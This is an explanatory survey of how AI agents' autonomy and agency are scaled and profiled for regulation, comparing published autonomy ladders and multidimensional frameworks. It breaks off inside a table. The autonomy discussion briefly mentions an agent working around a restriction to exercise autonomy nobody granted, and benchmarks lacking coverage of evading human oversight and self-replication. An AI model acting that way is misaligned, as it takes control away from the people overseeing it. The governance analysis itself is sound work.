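# Measuring degrees of agency in deployed AI systems for governance

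## What is being measured, and why regulators want it measured

An AI agent is an AI system, usually a language model plus software and tools, that takes actions in an environment towards a goal. Some agents do very little on their own. A coding assistant, for example, may suggest a line and wait for the programmer to accept it. Others open files, send messages and spend money unsupervised for long stretches. Measuring degrees of agency means placing each agent on the range between these extremes, so that regulators, developers and the companies that deploy agents can decide how closely people must supervise it.

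Writers on AI governance have treated agency as a matter of degree since about 2023. That year, Chan and colleagues published a paper on the harms of "increasingly agentic" algorithmic systems, and Shavit and colleagues defined an agentic system by its ability to act consistently towards goals over an extended period without anyone having specified its behaviour beforehand. This definition allows for degrees, because a system can act more or less consistently and for longer or shorter periods.

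Measuring agency by degree also avoids a dispute over what counts as an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no widely accepted definition and compare those of two leading developers. OpenAI defines agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks on someone's behalf, while Anthropic defines them as systems in which the model directs its own process and tool use. A program that files expense reports by a fixed script arguably meets the first definition but not the second. Lassiter and Bent prefer to ask how much "agenticness" a system has, meaning how far it shows the characteristics people associate with agents.

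### From a language model to an agent

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. If a user asks it for a train to Munich, it may describe one, but it can't buy the ticket. To build an agent, a developer wraps the model in a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Tools are functions the model can call, such as searching a website, running code or sending an email. Memory keeps the results of earlier steps available for later ones. The loop returns the outcome of each action to the model, which then plans the next.

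*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an agent by its loop, because the loop lets a system work through a problem in several steps and change strategy when one fails. Chess engines and self-driving cars also have such loops, so an agent need not contain a language model. The software around the model that runs the loop can also include approval checkpoints, where the run stops until a person agrees to the next action. Two agents built on the same model can therefore differ greatly in how much they do alone.

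An agent's developer builds the model or the agent itself, and its deployer puts it to use in a product or a workplace. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines the user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. When a chatbot passes a patient's question to a specialised medical agent, for example, the chatbot is that agent's user. The principal is the person, organisation or other system on whose behalf the agent acts. If an employee tells a purchasing agent to order chairs with the company's money, the employee is the user and the company is the principal.

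These roles matter because control over an agent is often split between them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that businesses build on HubSpot's platform using OpenAI's models. HubSpot cannot foresee everything these agents will be used for, and the businesses have no way to inspect the underlying model. Anyone who wants to score such an agent has to collect information from several parties, since each has only part of it.

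### Agency, autonomy and capability

Feng and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy, two terms people often use interchangeably. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, reading "intention" loosely enough to cover software. In practice, an agent's tools limit its agency. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement.

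Their example is an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It can hardly affect anything, so its agency is low. But if it runs all day in the background of an application, doing calculations that nobody supervises, its autonomy is high. An agent that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback has higher agency and lower autonomy. A single score for "how agentic" each system is would hide this difference, which matters because a supervisor would reduce agency by taking away tools and adjust autonomy by adding or removing check-ins.

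Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, accept the distinction between autonomy and agency and give agency its own scale, which runs from a model with no tools to one that makes hard-to-undo changes to official records. But they object to treating the two as independent in practice. Humans can catch fewer errors when they are less involved, so Safin and Balta argue that a system that acts alone must have less agency to stay reliable. This seems right as advice about which combinations are wise, but the two properties are still distinct, and stating the advice requires a score for each.

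*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses "agency" more broadly than Feng and colleagues do, and counts autonomy as one of its dimensions. Most measurement proposals do the same. In this broader sense, agency is the degree to which a system pursues goals through its own choice of actions. What Feng and colleagues call agency is then another dimension, roughly the system's reach.

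Capability is a separate property, defined as what a system can do when it tries and is free to act. Feng and colleagues point out that a highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and that a weak agent can work alone on simple, well-defined tasks.

### What a system can do, may do and does

Autonomy needs to be further divided into permitted and exercised autonomy. Permitted autonomy is what the developer or deployer lets a system do without asking, and exercised autonomy is what the system actually does without a human stepping in.

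Workplaces already separate capability from permission when they require a competent junior to get a signature. *ARC* (2026), a governance proposal for robots, treats capability as a property of the system, whereas permission depends on where the system works, whom it serves and who is watching. Being fit to run a warehouse by itself does not give a robot permission to run a care home in the same way.

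*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the oil company ExxonMobil applies the idea, rating capability on one five-level scale and permitted autonomy on another. One of its systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. Reviewers put its capability at level 4, since it can break a request such as "find and fix data gaps" into steps and carry them out. The company runs it at level 3, with a person approving consequential actions, because a bad repair can corrupt other data downstream. A second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of level 3 but runs at level 2, where it only gives advice, because nobody can undo a sizing mistake once the equipment is down the well.

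Both cases come from one firm and were chosen to illustrate that firm's own framework, and Zheng and colleagues leave the question of how much reviewers' judgements vary to later work. The scheme also treats capability as an upper limit on permission. The calculator agent fits this somewhat poorly, because it can do almost nothing and yet runs unsupervised without much cause for alarm.

An AI system can exercise less autonomy than people permit, or more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, often stopped to ask for clarification when it could have carried on, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. An agent that works around a restriction, by contrast, exercises autonomy nobody gave it. Measuring exercised autonomy therefore requires a record of the system's behaviour, because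 settings and contracts show only what it is allowed to do.

A model therefore has no autonomy level of its own. Anthropic treats autonomy as a property of a deployment, shaped by the model, the user and the product together. Feng and colleagues define five levels, which run from the user as operator to the user as observer. Staufer and colleagues found single products that span most of this range. Ordinary chat is at the lowest level, while a "deep research" mode in the same product reaches level 3 or above. The level also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. In ExxonMobil's data-repair system, each component agent has level 3 capability, and the whole has level 4.

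### Why regulators want degrees

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that governance frameworks that don't distinguish degrees of agency risk holding very different agents to the same standards, creating needless barriers for some and dangerous gaps in the oversight of others. An agent that follows a predefined workflow may need little supervision, while one that chooses its own course may need safety checks before release and monitoring afterwards.

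Regulators can err by making rules for agents too strict or too light. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that human oversight can be expensive enough to defeat the purpose of an agent, which is to work without people. Anthropic, which has a stake because it sells agents, warns that requiring human approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. *Regulating AI Agents* also says that emergency shut-offs and rollbacks may not always work on agents that act too fast for people to follow or take actions nobody can reverse. A light rule written for chatbots would fail to address such agents.

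The proposed remedy is proportionate oversight, under which duties are stricter for riskier systems. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites a World Economic Forum model in which oversight grows with the autonomy people grant an agent, then shows that few official rules or standards exist for applying it. In April 2026 the three main US federal bank regulators issued joint guidance on managing model risk. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote but still holds each bank responsible for governing whatever it leaves out. The US standards agency, NIST, has started an initiative on standards for agents, but those standards are still being written.

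More autonomy may not mean more risk. Anthropic had its model Claude rate both, from 1 to 10, for nearly a million individual actions by agents. Automated checks of a computer system's health averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. A rule based on autonomy alone would therefore be stricter on the system checks than on the retrieval of medical records.

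### From a concept to a legal duty

To require a company to keep a supervisor on duty because its AI system acts on its own, a regulator needs five things: a concept, a scale, an instrument, a score and a duty. The concept might be autonomy. The scale divides it into levels and defines what separates them. The instrument is the procedure for assigning a level, perhaps having a reviewer fill in a checklist, testing the system in a simulated office or running a program that reads usage logs. Applying the instrument to a particular deployment produces a score, say level 4. A legal rule then attaches a duty to that score.

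The first four links follow a framework from political science that *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts to the evaluation of generative AI. Social scientists have long measured things like democracy and ideology, which nobody can observe directly and whose meaning people dispute. They first narrow the broad idea to an explicit definition, and only then build instruments to measure it. This separates disputes about the concept, such as whether an agent that consults another AI system counts as "supervised", from technical disputes about the instrument, such as whether a given log-reading program correctly detects consultation. Lawyers, users and the public can join the disputes about the concept. If nobody has written the definition down, whoever builds the instrument also decides what the concept means, while appearing to settle only a technical question.

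An error at any step leading to a regulatory duty affects the duty itself. For example, if a test measures the wrong concept, regulators who rely on it will misplace the obligation, even if the test is careful and its score is precise.

### Why level 4 is not twice level 2

Most arithmetic on autonomy levels is meaningless because the levels form an ordinal scale, which records only order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest) without implying that the steps are equal. A ratio scale, such as mass in kilograms or time in seconds, has equal steps and a true zero, so 4 kilograms is twice 2 kilograms.

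Autonomy levels are ordinal, meaning they rank systems without measuring the distance between ranks. On ExxonMobil's scale of permitted autonomy, the move from level 3 to level 4 ends human supervision of individual steps and allows irreversible actions. That move need not be the same size as the move from level 1 to level 2, so relabeling the five levels 1, 2, 3, 10 and 50 would preserve all the information in the scale.

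That relabelling can change how averages compare. If one company runs two agents at levels 2 and 4, and another runs two at level 3, both average 3. With the new labels, the first company's average rises to 6 and the second's stays at 3, although no agent has changed. The same concern applies to Anthropic's ratings. The company describes them as comparative indicators but reports their means, which treats the steps between ratings as equal. The wide gap between 8.0 and 3.2 probably reflects a real difference, but the gap between automated cryptocurrency trading (7.7) and automatic meeting reminders (7.6) could easily result from how the scale was numbered.

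An ordinal scale is enough for many legal rules. A rule that applies "at level 4 and above" requires only the order of the levels, but a fine proportional to the level, or a total across several dimensions, also depends on how far apart the levels are, which an ordinal scale doesn't measure.

### Proxies, validity and reliability

Suppose someone steps on a bathroom scale each morning to see how fit they are. Weight is a proxy, something observable that stands in for what they want to know. The scale is reliable if it shows the same figure when they step off and on again, or if two people read the same number from the dial. It is a valid measure of fitness only if weight tracks fitness, and weight may not, since a runner who takes up strength training can grow both heavier and fitter. Even a perfectly reliable scale can therefore mislead. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating systems that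 people use together with AI, includes a check for this problem.

A common proxy for an agent's autonomy is running time, the minutes it works before it stops or someone interrupts it. Anthropic uses this measure but calls it imperfect. The company sells a fast mode that produces output 2.5 times as quickly. An agent in that mode can finish the same job sooner with no more human involvement, and so appear less autonomous. Running time is also a ratio scale, which makes it look more exact than it is. A forty-minute run is twice as long as a twenty-minute one but does not necessarily show twice the autonomy.

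Reliability matters legally because if one reviewer puts an agent at level 3 and another puts it at level 4, the deployer's duties depend on who did the review. Validity is harder to check because there is no agreed true value to compare a score with. Checking it includes asking whether a test covers the whole concept or only the part that is easy to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports an analysis that sorted 194,955 questions from public AI benchmarks by the model capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned reliable performance. Evading human oversight, self-replication and autonomous AI development had no coverage.

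Validity also depends on what the score is for. Wallach and colleagues hold that an instrument validated in one context needs checking again before use in another. If a five-level scale works for an oil company's internal reviews, where everyone wants the project to go well, a regulator would still need new evidence that it is valid before using it to assess a company with a reason to score low.

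## Autonomy levels for AI agents

Most autonomy scales are short lists of numbered levels, from a system that does nothing unasked to one that works alone. A reviewer picks the level whose description best fits the agent and reports its number. The number's meaning depends on the rule that separates each level from the next, which varies by scale. A system may move up when it takes over decisions from a person, when people lose ways to intervene, when it can do more tasks, or when it can take more kinds of action.

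### Ten levels for undersea robots

In the 1970s, engineers wanted machines to do underwater work that was too deep or dangerous for divers. They could not yet build a robot that worked alone, so they looked for ways to divide the work between a computer and an operator at the surface. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) describes ten ways to do this.

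At level 1 the human makes and carries out every decision. Over the next three levels the computer offers options and then recommends one. At level 5 it acts on its recommendation if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human stops it in time. From level 7 upwards the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ mainly in what it tells the human. It reports every time at level 7, only on request at level 8, and at the top it reports only what it decides to pass on.

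The ten levels don't show which part of a job the computer has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and grades each one separately. For example, a hospital monitor might read a patient's vital signs and calculate the risk of heart failure, but leave a doctor to choose and deliver the treatment. It would score high for gathering and analysing and low for deciding and acting. On the original ten-level scale it would be near the bottom, even if almost everything the doctor knew about the patient came from the monitor.

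Parasuraman and colleagues meant their model as an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate, and to what extent. Jamieson and Skraaning, however, agree with the human factors researcher David Kaber that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions can be frustratingly far from what happens in real workplaces. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replies that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others can address some of Kaber's concerns about its usefulness in design.

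The dispute matters for oversight because autonomy levels can accurately describe what the human and the agent each do, yet be a poor guide to how well the arrangement will work. A rule that requires a human supervisor for every level 3 agent relies on a prediction that the supervisor will notice mistakes.

### From tool to agent

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) brought autonomy levels into the debate about general-purpose AI. Its main scale grades progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) by comparing a system's performance with that of skilled people. The paper also defines six levels of autonomy, based on how a person and the AI work together.

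Level 0 is no AI. The scale includes it because people sometimes have good reason to do without AI, as in a driving test. At level 1 the AI is a tool for small sub-tasks, such as a grammar checker. At level 2 it is a consultant that does substantial work, such as summarising a set of documents, but only when asked. At level 3 it is a collaborator that sets goals and divides tasks with a person on equal terms. At level 4 it is an expert that leads the work while a human gives guidance, and at level 5 it is a fully autonomous agent. In 2023 the only example given for level 5 was a future personal assistant, marked as not yet unlocked.

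They describe higher levels of autonomy as "unlocked" by greater capability, meaning that better performance makes those levels workable. Designers and users still choose which level to adopt, and may prefer a low one. Their definition of level 5 is awkward for regulators because it assumes that a fully autonomous AI acts as people intend without constant oversight and knows when to consult them. The agent a regulator would most want to find, one that runs unattended and behaves badly, therefore has no obvious place among the levels.

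### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define their five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Their "consultant" is the user at level 3, who answers the agent's questions, whereas Morris and colleagues use the word for the AI at level 2, which answers a person's questions.

To show that an agent's autonomy level can change while everything else stays fixed, Feng and colleagues imagine one agent that can operate a computer, browse the web, run code and write documents. The user makes the same request at each level, asking for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

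At level 1, the user acts as operator and plans the research. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report at the press of a button and offers code completions as the user charts data. The user controls the whole plan and makes the judgements, such as which sources to trust. The agent takes no action that the user hasn't asked for or approved.

At level 2, the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits before dividing up the work. The agent reads and summarises reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses the data. When the agent finds a paywalled article, it tells the user, who decides to skip it. Both write in a shared document, where the user can see the agent's progress and change its text. If the agent gets stuck in an endless search or invents references, the user can take over its task at any point.

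A user who is a consultant (level 3) has less control. The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user which parts of the literature deserve a closer look and whether its references seem reliable. The user can pause the agent, comment and request changes, for example asking it to delay the data analysis until they have seen its research questions. But the user may not be able to take over the work or edit it directly, so their influence depends on how well the agent responds to messages.

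At level 4, the user becomes an approver. Before the work starts, the user can list the actions that need permission, such as logging in to a website. The agent displays its plan but doesn't wait for comments, and it chooses its own datasets. It interrupts the user only when something blocks it, such as a missing password, or when it needs approval for a decision. Before writing the report, it proposes an informal, bulleted document and asks the user to confirm, whereas a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants.

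At level 5, the user is an observer. The agent produces a complete report with code and figures from the original request, working around any obstacle by itself. The user can read the agent's activity logs and press an emergency switch that stops everything, but cannot correct the agent's course. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They see a better argument for using them in sealed test environments, or where the material is so complex that human input would make the result worse.

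As of June 2025, they put Microsoft Copilot at level 1, OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator at level 2, Google's Gemini Deep Research at level 3 and the coding agent Devin at level 4. Their level 5 examples were research systems, including The AI Scientist, which automates scientific studies.

The five levels describe permitted autonomy, because they depend on the controls a developer builds in. An agent's exercised autonomy can be higher. Feng and colleagues worry that a level 4 user will lose interest and approve requests without reading them. The agent would then have about as little supervision as a level 5 agent but still be classified as level 4.

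### Does capability set the level?

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make independently of an agent's capabilities. Their research example illustrates the claim but can't prove it, since nobody built and compared the five versions. ExxonMobil's two systems are better evidence, because the company runs both one level below their rated capability. Zheng and colleagues add that the data-repair system could also run at level 2, where it would recommend repairs for people to carry out and its capability rating would stay the same.

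On some scales, developers can't choose an agent's level. *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (2024) defines levels by what an agent can do in several areas of research, and the weakest area determines the overall level. In its example, an agent with level 3 skills in running experiments but only level 2 skills in reasoning and forming hypotheses counts as level 2. Its developer can't raise the level by removing an approval step.

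*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) proposes six levels of autonomy, from none to full autonomy in all conditions. A level 2 agent can carry out well-defined sub-tasks alone. To reach level 3, it must also recognise when a situation is beyond its competence and hand control to a person. A developer can tell an agent to do this, but its success depends on its abilities.

Feng and colleagues' middle levels have similar requirements. A level 3 agent needs some idea of what its user knows and when to ask, and a level 4 agent has to tell which actions are important enough to need approval. A level 5 agent needs no such skill because it never consults anyone, so in this respect it is the easiest to build. The test that Feng and colleagues suggest for assigning levels also depends on capability. It measures how little human help an agent needs to succeed, so a stronger model could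 score higher with no change in its design.

Like Feng and colleagues, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes autonomy from capability. It sets out six levels for AI systems that do research and recommends that scientists report autonomy separately from capability, generality, scale, reliability, scientific significance and risk. But its levels are defined partly by what a system can do. A level 1 system performs one bounded task, such as analysing data, while a level 3 system chooses experiments, runs them and updates a model within a question that people have set. A system that can't run experiments therefore stays below level 3, however much freedom its owners give it.

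The claim that autonomy is a design decision therefore holds for what a system is allowed to do, but many published levels also reflect what it can do. A regulator who sees only the level can't tell whether a low one reflects a cautious deployer or a weak system.

### What moves a system up a level

Lassiter and Bent compare three of these ladders by their focus. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ladder, which they adapted from the levels of driving automation, focuses on the tasks an agent performs. Morris and colleagues' ladder focuses on the agent's role, and Feng and colleagues' on the user's role. Other ladders differ in further ways, even where they seem to address the same question.

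*An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen et al., 2026) distinguishes four kinds of decision-making authority: to carry out a task, to break it into parts, to start new tasks, and to change how the team works, including who takes part. Agents at the lowest two levels have none of these, although those at the second may make suggestions. Agents at the third level have authority to carry out tasks, those at the fourth can also divide and start them, and those at the fifth can also change how the team works.

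This is clearer than most ladders because a reviewer can answer four yes-or-no questions. But those questions have sixteen possible combinations of answers, and the five levels cover only four. For example, an agent might start a security scan whenever it finds new code but always follow a fixed script. It can start and carry out tasks but not divide them, and no level matches that. Hasan and colleagues also match their levels to Sheridan and Verplank's ten, but only approximately, since the old level 6 falls under both the third and fourth of the new levels.

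Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, also rank systems by who decides, but they compare the model with the program around it. At the lowest level, the program only prints the model's output. At the second, the model chooses between two paths that a programmer has written. At the third, it chooses which tool to use and with what inputs, and at the fourth, whether to continue and what step to take next. At the highest level, it writes new code and runs it. They argue that risk to people grows as the system gains control, and that developers should not build systems at the highest level. An inspector could place a system on this scale largely from its code, without knowing whether anyone watches it run.

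Autonomy scales for laboratory AI often rank systems by the actions they can take. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) puts a system that only gives advice at level 1. A system that can call software and databases but can't move anything physical is at level 2, and one that selects and runs experiments within a predefined safe area is at level 4. Writing a good plan for an experiment doesn't raise a system's level if a chemist still has to carry it out.

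| Ladder | What raises the level | Example of a step up |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Who decides, and then what the human hears | From acting on approval (5) to acting unless stopped (6) |
| Morris and colleagues | Who leads the work | From waiting for a request (2) to setting goals together (3) |
| Feng and colleagues | How the user can intervene | From a user who can take over (2) to one who can ask for changes (3) |
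| Hasan and colleagues | Authority over tasks and the team | From carrying out tasks (AL2) to starting them (AL3) |
| Mitchell and colleagues | How much of the program's course the model decides | From choosing a tool to deciding whether to continue |
| Mirsky | Which tasks the agent can handle, including handing over | From doing sub-tasks (2) to recognising its limits (3) |
| *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* | Which parts of research the system does | From linking several tasks (2) to choosing and running experiments (3) |
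| *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* | Which actions are open to the system | From giving advice (1) to running software (2) |
| Zheng and colleagues, permitted autonomy | Human supervision, scope and reversibility | From supervised steps (3) to unsupervised ones (4) |

When a ladder combines several criteria, a higher level may not mean more autonomy by every criterion. On ExxonMobil's scale of permitted autonomy, a level 1 agent carries out small tasks when a person calls it, whereas a level 2 agent only gives advice. Level 2 is higher because advice can affect larger decisions, but it allows the agent fewer actions, which is why the chemistry ladder puts advice at the bottom.

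### The same agent, high and low

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that send email, manage files and run commands on a computer by themselves. It rates them at only level 2 of Mirsky's scale, which goes up to 5, because they can't reliably tell when a task is beyond them or when to defer to their owner.

The same agents would rank much higher on Mitchell and colleagues' five-level scale. They plan and act over many rounds, which puts them on at least the fourth level. They arguably reach the fifth because they can run commands, which lets a model write and execute a program.

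Both ratings are reasonable by their own criteria, but they would have opposite effects if used in a rule. If strict duties began at level 3 of Mirsky's scale, these agents would be exempt because they lack the judgement to ask for help, even though that lack makes them more dangerous to leave unsupervised.

Feng and colleagues' calculator agent, which runs calculations continuously without supervision, shows the opposite pattern. It belongs near the top of their scale because its user does almost nothing. On Mitchell and colleagues' scale, it would be at the middle level at most, because its model can choose only what to calculate.

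### Is one number enough?

The main objection to autonomy levels is that a single number does not show which function the system has taken over or in what setting. Parasuraman and colleagues addressed the question of function in 2000 by grading four functions separately, but most recent scales for AI agents have returned to a single grade. One agent at Feng and colleagues' level 4 might gather and analyse documents while another at the same level makes payments.

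Hasan and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy level as the result of the task, the context and the way the team works together. The same agent can therefore have one level when it changes a prototype and another when it changes software in a regulated industry. Zheng and colleagues similarly argue that how easily mistakes can be undone depends on the setting. A coding agent's changes to a project with a full version history are easy to reverse, but an agent's commands to a chemical plant are not.

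Morris and colleagues cite the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's observation that a system can have a lot of both automation and human control. A ladder can obscure this by suggesting that the two always trade off. An agent might do all of a job by itself while its user can see every step, stop it and reverse what it has done. Feng and colleagues' levels don't fit this agent well, because the user's controls shrink as the agent does more.

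*Mind The Gap* (2026) goes further and calls it a fallacy to treat autonomy as a matter of level at all. It argues that agentic systems differ from earlier software in their architecture, and that official texts overlook this difference when they refer to "varying levels of autonomy". The criticism is fair for texts that don't define their levels, but less convincing against well-defined levels, which rank systems without implying that they differ by small or equal steps. Mitchell and colleagues, for example, treat one change of architecture, the point where the model begins to control the loop, as a separate level.

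Defenders of ladders reply that people can understand and use them. Zheng and colleagues point out that lawyers and risk managers often help to assess autonomy in large companies, and that these reviewers may ignore a complicated scheme or apply it inconsistently. For this reason they kept to five levels and gave them informal names, from "hands on" to "mind off". *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, borrows the five levels of Feng and colleagues' ladder to describe the agent's relation to its user. This shows that the ladder is convenient, but not that two reviewers would give the same agent the same score.

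A modest fix is to report two numbers. Zheng and colleagues pair permission with capability. Safin and Balta pair autonomy with agency, meaning the reach of the agent's actions, and adapt their autonomy levels from Feng and colleagues. The two schemes treat reversibility differently. Zheng and colleagues count it towards permitted autonomy, so an agent whose actions can't be undone needs a higher level of permission to act without approval. Safin and Balta count it towards agency, because a person's approval doesn't make an action easier to undo. Removing an agent's undo function, with nothing else changed, could therefore raise its autonomy score under Zheng and colleagues' scheme but not under Safin and Balta's.

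## Profiles that score several dimensions of agency

Measuring autonomy alongside capability or reach still leaves out things a supervisor may want to know, such as how many kinds of work an agent can do. Several researchers therefore score agents on four or more dimensions and report the scores side by side as an agentic profile. A self-driving car's profile, for example, might show high autonomy and a narrow range of tasks.

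### Where the dimensions come from

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, did not try to draw a line between agents and other software. They listed four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is how far the system can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do it.
- Directness of impact is how far its actions affect the world without a human in between.
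- Goal-directedness is how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

One example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, reads the papers and writes up the results. A more agentic system needs only the topic to find the papers and compile the review itself, and the user may have no way to tell it which papers matter.

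Chan and colleagues left autonomy off the list because they thought the word combined things they wanted to keep separate. They matched it most closely to directness of impact but saw some overlap with the other three. They described many factory robots as highly autonomous but without agency, since the robots never leave the factory and affect only the product they are making. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) later attributed the new risks of agents to the same four characteristics.

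Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues proposed a different set of four dimensions in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper. Goal complexity covers how hard a system's goals would be for a human and how wide a range of goals it can achieve. Environmental complexity covers the settings in which it can succeed, including how many domains, parties and tools they involve. Adaptability is how well it copes with the unexpected, and independent execution is how reliably it works with little human supervision. These dimensions are closer to capability than Chan and colleagues' are, because a system scores higher mainly by succeeding at harder tasks.

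Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compared seven definitions of an agent, the earliest from 1995, and identified four properties: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is an agent's ability to perceive and affect its environment. They concede that not every definition mentions generality, and Shavit and colleagues had explicitly treated it as separate from how agentic a system is. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, have since used the four properties to describe what agents are, but did not score any agents on them.

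In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) counts a system as an agent only if it has a lasting effect on its environment, pursues goals through several planned steps and keeps track of the state of its surroundings. Basic chatbots do not meet these conditions. Bent grades the systems that do as threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence, learning and adaptation, and autonomy. Temporal coherence, the main addition to earlier lists, means keeping a consistent record of what has happened and using it. Bent calls the overall property "agenticness" because "agency" suggests intention and moral standing.

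In one example, Bent grades a robot vacuum cleaner as threshold for environmental interaction and goal-directed behaviour because it has simple sensors and one goal. It gets an intermediate grade for temporal coherence because it stores maps and cleaning history, and for autonomy because it works alone and returns to its charger. Learning is its weakest dimension because it can't improve with experience. It has no obvious grade there, since even the threshold grade requires some learning. Bent describes the example profiles as purely illustrative and asks for quantitative metrics. Lassiter and Bent later collected existing metrics and sorted them under the five dimensions.

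The choice of dimensions also depends on what a profile is for. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency*, a philosophical account of which AI systems are agents, keeps goal-directedness, direct impact and long-term planning and adds autonomy and the ability to act for reasons, the last of which matters more for philosophy than for safety inspections.

### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's framework is the most fully specified of these for governance. Three of its dimensions have a direct scale from 0 to 5.

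| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Pursues no goal | Can do no task in any domain |
| 1 | Does one task; the principal directly oversees the others | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks; the principal stays ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Masters closely related tasks, such as board games |
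| 3 | Does most tasks; the principal gives input on critical decisions | Splits a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works in domains that need different cognitive abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks in certain circumstances; the principal oversees the rest | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard | Works in most human cognitive domains |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Also generates its own goals and interprets vague ones | Does every human cognitive task |

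Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explain goal complexity by comparing a goal to a maze, which gets harder with more steps and more choices at each turn. Setting a country's interest rate, for example, is a more complex goal than switching off a light. Goals also become more complex when an agent must balance competing aims, such as when a drone has to search as much ground as possible while saving energy and avoiding hazards. They suggest that the number of steps in a plan, compared with the number a human would need, could serve as a proxy for goal complexity.

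Lassiter and Bent point out that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel never define "mastery", which their generality scale depends on. They suggest borrowing a standard from behavioural research, which judges mastery by how accurately a learner performs and how often they repeat that performance. Without such a standard, two reviewers could agree on everything an agent does and still give it different scores.

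A matrix combines two judgements, causal impact and type of environment, into an efficacy level. Causal impact is how much the agent can change within its environment. An observation-only agent changes nothing, a constrained agent has small, local and temporary effects, an intermediate agent makes substantial and lasting changes, and a comprehensive agent comes close to full control. The environment can be simulated, mediated or physical. A simulated environment has fixed boundaries and often a reset button. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people who interpret its output or act on it. In a physical environment, the agent handles tangible objects without human help, and the results may be irreversible.

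| Causal impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Below the top row, each step down or to the right adds one level. An agent can therefore reach level 3 with complete control of a simulation, moderate influence through people, or a few limited actions in the physical world. It's not obvious that these deserve the same score. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the matrix only as a heuristic. They say its weightings may need adjusting for particular uses, and that speed, scale and reversibility could be added. They also mention empowerment, a mathematical measure of an agent's influence over its surroundings, as a possible way to quantify causal impact.

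A more practical problem is that many software agents fit none of the three environments. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI adviser that recommends trades with an agent that executes trades worth millions of dollars. The agent that executes trades is not in a simulation, doesn't work through a human and moves no tangible objects, and neither does an agent that deletes a company's database. A reviewer would have to stretch either "mediated" or "physical" to cover such agents, and the choice changes their efficacy rating by one level.

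### The four example profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply the scales to AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; ChatGPT-3.5 as a plain chatbot; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as browser control; and Waymo's self-driving car.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
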